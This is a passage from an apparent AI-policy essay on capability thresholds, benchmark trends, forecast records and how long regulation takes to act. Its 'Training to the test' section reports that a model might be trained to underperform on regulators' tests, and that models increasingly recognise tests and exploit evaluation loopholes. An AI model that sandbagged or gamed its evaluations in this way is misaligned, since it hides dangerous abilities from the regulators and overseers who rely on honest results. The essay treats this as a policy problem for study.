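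The argument about agreement works only for levels that nobody has reached. Other treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. One, by Tolga Bilge, would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier developers starts at four times that level, so Bilge's treaty would have banned every model that brings a company under the California law. The companies and countries that such a treaty would restrict already know who they are and have reason to resist.

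### Stages out of order, or several at once

Staged thresholds may not give warning in time if AI reaches the stages in an unexpected order. In 2023 a legislator might reasonably have expected AI to do ordinary office work before it could solve research-level mathematics. By November 2026 the best models had solved very hard mathematical problems. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. A law that applied its mathematics stage only to models that had already passed its office-work stage would not have applied the mathematics stage to any of the six.

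A single score can rank models in the wrong order for a particular risk. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. Astra led overall with 166 points and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A regulator worried about automated AI research, which involves a lot of programming, would have had good reason to examine Fable 5.1 first. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the stages independent, so that each dangerous ability triggers its own duties regardless of what else the model can do.

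AI can also pass several thresholds in quick succession. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 88%. If a law had set thresholds at 25%, 50% and 75%, AI would have passed all of them in about half a year.

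Progress on paid work has been slower overall but also uneven. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent can complete a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index was new. By July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 managed 8.3% and Fable 5 managed 15.8%. Anthropic had released these two models less than two weeks apart. A regulator who set a threshold at 10% and saw Opus 4.8's result might have expected to have months to prepare. (The newer agents also had better harnesses, so the models account for only part of the rise since the index began.)

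### Stages passed inside a company

Outsiders can test only the models they can access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so nobody could evaluate it independently. Even Fable 5 was hard for independent testers to evaluate, because its safeguards sent some requests to the older Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of tasks run by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, so its results partly measured the older model. Someone who stole Fable 5 might get it without those safeguards.

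In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that a model can be dangerous before release, or even before training is complete. Someone could steal it, its developers could misuse it, or it could speed up AI research until people could no longer monitor the work. The paper's plan for internal reporting is meant for a hypothetical AGI project run by the US government, but it would suit a private company too. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a list, and whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computation.

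OpenAI's framework at the time called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, tests would come roughly every four, eight and ten months, all less often than a quarterly report. But if growth sped up to 81-fold a year, effective compute would double in under two months, and OpenAI's rule would give the earliest notice. Using both compute thresholds and quarterly reports protects against a wrong guess about the pace of growth.

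Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends setting the threshold for reporting an ability well below the threshold for pausing work. Otherwise, leaders would first hear about a dangerous ability when they already had to pause.

### Training to the test

Developers have reasons to prepare a model for a well-known test, and doing so can make its score a poor guide to what it can do. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard after tuning it for conversation. The version Meta released to the public was substantially different. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced a model's results. It can be hard for an outsider to rule out that a developer with such access trained on the answers, though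 the access alone doesn't show that OpenAI did.

Once a high score brings legal duties, a developer has an incentive to score low. It could train a model to do badly on the regulator's questions while keeping the underlying ability. A model may also behave differently during tests without anyone intending it to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which could hide dangerous abilities.

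Regulators can keep test questions secret and change them often, but a more realistic trial is harder to game. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to start with the evidence that would convince policymakers and the public, then work backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example is a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. A safe version would have to use harmless substitutes and would take longer than a written exam, so the better evidence would leave regulators with less lead time.

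### An unmet milestone as false reassurance

AI can become dangerous before it reaches a milestone that brings stricter rules, but announcing the milestone may lead people to assume that AI is safe until then. In Make Me a Million-Bench, a trial of AI-run businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales. Three months earlier, OpenAI had designated the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity. An official who watched only for profitable AI firms would have seen little cause for concern.

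Tests for dangerous abilities can mislead in the same way. Righetti argues that a model that cannot do what a test requires probably does not pose that risk, but a model that can is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions well but be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. The first claim depends on how reliably the test detects the ability. Suppose 10 of 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects it in eight of them with no false alarms. The test clears 92 models, two of which are dangerous. If models learn to recognize the test and it detects only four, it clears 96, six of which are dangerous.

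Miotti objects to company frameworks largely for this reason. He argues that companies using them presume a model is safe until testers find a danger, although nobody has a complete list of dangers or reliable tests for them all. He would put the burden of proof on developers, as the nuclear industry does. The UK's AI Security Institute has likewise said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. If so, developers could not meet Miotti's standard either, and his rule would in practice ban the most advanced models until the science improved. Such a ban would be hard to justify for an agent that sells office chairs, though it may be justified if the danger is extinction.

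### How far AI moves while a law takes effect

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. This gives a rough way to estimate how much AI would improve during a regulator's response. The other figures below are assumptions:

- Officials take 3 months to detect that a model has reached a milestone.
- The legislature takes 12 months to pass a law.
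- The law phases in its duties over 18 months, the delay that the SAFE AI Act draft sets for most of its measures.

The total is 33 months, or 2.75 years:

2.75 × 14 = 38.5 points

A government can shorten the delay by passing the law before anyone reaches the milestone.

| When the legislature acts | Delay after the milestone | Rise in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| After detection, with a phase-in | 3 + 12 + 18 = 33 months | 38.5 points |
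| Beforehand, with a phase-in that starts on detection | 3 + 18 = 21 months | 24.5 points |
| Beforehand, with duties that apply on detection | 3 months | 3.5 points |

A lead of 38.5 points is slightly more than the 36 points between GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, which scored 162 in June 2026. A government that began writing a law when it saw GPT-4 might therefore have ended up applying it to something like Fable 5. A lead of 3.5 points is about the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart.

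The result depends heavily on the pace of progress. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Over 33 months, the score would rise by about 22 points at the slower pace and 41 at the faster one. OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, so even 15 points a year may be too low for the next few years. Progress could instead slow if companies ran short of money or chips. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger, since a small gain could matter greatly if it let a model complete the last step of an attack.

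The calculation also assumes that officials start looking as soon as the ability exists. If a company used a model internally for six months before anyone outside knew about it, the best score would rise by another 7 points.

The same arithmetic shows how far below the danger level a threshold has to be. Suppose experts believed a serious danger would begin at 190 points. A government that needed 33 months to act would have to set its threshold at 151.5, which Gemini 3 Pro passed in November 2025. By mid-August 2026, nine companies had models above that level. A government that needed only three months could set it at 186.5. A slow government therefore has to regulate many more harmless models to get the same protection.

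A law passed in advance is hard to write because legislators have to describe an ability they have not yet seen. Sarma and colleagues advise against treating milestones as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances. They also observe that AI has passed professional exams and mastered supposedly difficult benchmarks, yet none of these achievements changed policy dramatically. That history can also be read as an argument for some automatic duties, since governments that kept their freedom to decide did very little with it.

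Detection and communication can probably be faster than the example assumes. In 1959 the United States set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in its first year CRITIC cut the time for such intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel between AI companies and regulators would save much less time than passing the law early, but it would cost little and require no predictions about what AI will do.

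### The record of milestone forecasts

Governments could tolerate long delays if forecasters could tell them years ahead when a milestone would arrive. So far, forecasts of AGI have changed too much for that. These are the main changes that Sarma and colleagues record:

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' median for machines that outperform people at every task (2022 and 2023 surveys) | 2060 | 2047 |
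| The same surveys' median for the full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| Metaculus median for AGI (2020 and early 2026) | About 2070 | About 2033 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* (earlier and late 2025) | About 2027 | About 2030 |

The two surveys were a year apart, but one median moved by 13 years and the other by 48. The wording of a question matters almost as much as its date, since different framings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Metaculus has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" AGI, some of which require abilities in robotics. Suleyman also changed the terms of his business test between 2023 and 2026, so his forecasts don't all refer to exactly the same achievement.

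Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, because people still disagree about whether it has arrived. Older predictions give little reason for confidence. An analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from predictions that had already failed.

Forecasts of test results are easier to check. When the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and skilled general forecasters systematically underestimated progress. Suleyman overestimated it, since the earliest dates he gave for his business milestone have passed without AI reaching it. These are only two examples, but they fit the broader pattern that AI has improved faster on tests than in practical work.

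Simple trends have done better over short periods. Epoch AI fitted its 14-point trend to models released up to 9 June 2026. For 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the trend gave a score of about 165, with a likely range of 162 to 171, and Astra scored 166 in Lee's analysis. A regulator could reasonably use such a trend to plan next quarter's tests. The 33-month calculation extends the trend about ten times as far, and another change like the arrival of reasoning models during that time could make the result badly wrong.

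Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chip makers planned around. An official forecast that AI would run companies by 2028 might likewise attract investors and bring the date forward.

### Harms before and after each milestone

A milestone can warn only of harms that come after it. The table compares AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, with an AI that can keep a small firm solvent without help. The first four harms or concerns in the table have already appeared to some degree, while the placement of the last two relative to the milestones is a judgement.

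| Harm or concern | AI that can run a small firm | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI in cyberattacks | After it began | After it began |
| AI might help novices make biological weapons | After the concern arose | After the concern arose |
| Demand falls for junior workers in some occupations | After the first signs | After the first signs |
| AI speeds up AI research | After it began | After it began |
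| Many managers and office workers lose their jobs | Probably before | Possibly after it begins |
| People lose control of highly capable AI | Probably before | Possibly at the same time |

Both milestones come too late to warn of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, and how an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software during a competition. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A government that waited for AGI or a profitable AI-run firm before regulating would not have responded to any of these developments.

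The business milestone is most useful as a warning about jobs. The experts reviewed the evidence in late 2025 and found no effect on overall employment, but some signs that employers wanted fewer early-career workers in occupations such as writing. An agent that could manage a firm would suggest that more senior work would be affected next. AGI, a system that outperforms people at most paid work, would be a poorer warning because many earlier systems would probably have already replaced people at some of that work. But if employers adopted AI slowly, even AGI could arrive before the largest job losses.

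The risk of losing control of an agent depends mostly on whether its owner can stop it, so success at selling chairs gives little warning by itself. The experts judged that the AI systems of 2025 lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

A warning about jobs is of little use if it comes too late for governments to prepare. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. If AI could run small firms 12 months before AGI arrived, a government that waited for the first milestone before starting the 33-month schedule would pass its law 3 months after AGI. The law's duties would take full effect 18 months after that.
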